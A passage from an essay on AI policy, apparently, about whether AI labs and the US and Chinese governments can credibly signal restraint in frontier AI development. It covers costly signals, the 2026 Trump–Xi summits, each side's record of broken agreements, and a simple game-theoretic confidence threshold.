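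CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals used Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude as an example. In the brief's categories, the six-week delay is a sunk cost and hosting evaluators is an installment cost, while a deposit or a legal penalty would tie a lab's hands. The autumn steps do very little to tie labs' hands, which is a stronger kind of signal than the other two.

### Could the United States and China trust each other to slow down?

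If Chinese labs were catching up, an agreement to slow down would put American labs under growing pressure. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to worries about China by arguing that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. To Beijing, this approach may look much like the plan Sacks and Gurley objected to, with the country in front asking the one behind to accept limits while keeping control of the best chips itself.

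After Trump and Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

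The two governments have therefore announced a way to talk, but no limit on what either may build. In one respect, this is less definite than what they had two years earlier. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

China has reasons to doubt an American promise to slow down. The United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and it has tightened and loosened its chip export controls several times since 2022. Chinese officials could reasonably expect a president's promise to last only until the next election or trade negotiation. They might also wonder whether the US government could hold its companies to a promise when it tells them to police themselves.

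American officials have their own reasons to doubt China's commitments. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw Chinese intrusions decline for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. China's record on emergency channels is more directly relevant. It cut off several military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until that November.

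Governments are also harder to reassure than companies because they have more at stake. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −4 in the game above instead of 0, a government needs to be 86 percent sure that the other side will hold back too. Embedded evaluators could lower that figure, but neither country has agreed to admit the other's inspectors to its labs. A government that used the new channel to report an incident it could have hidden would give the other better evidence of good faith than anything announced in Shenzhen.
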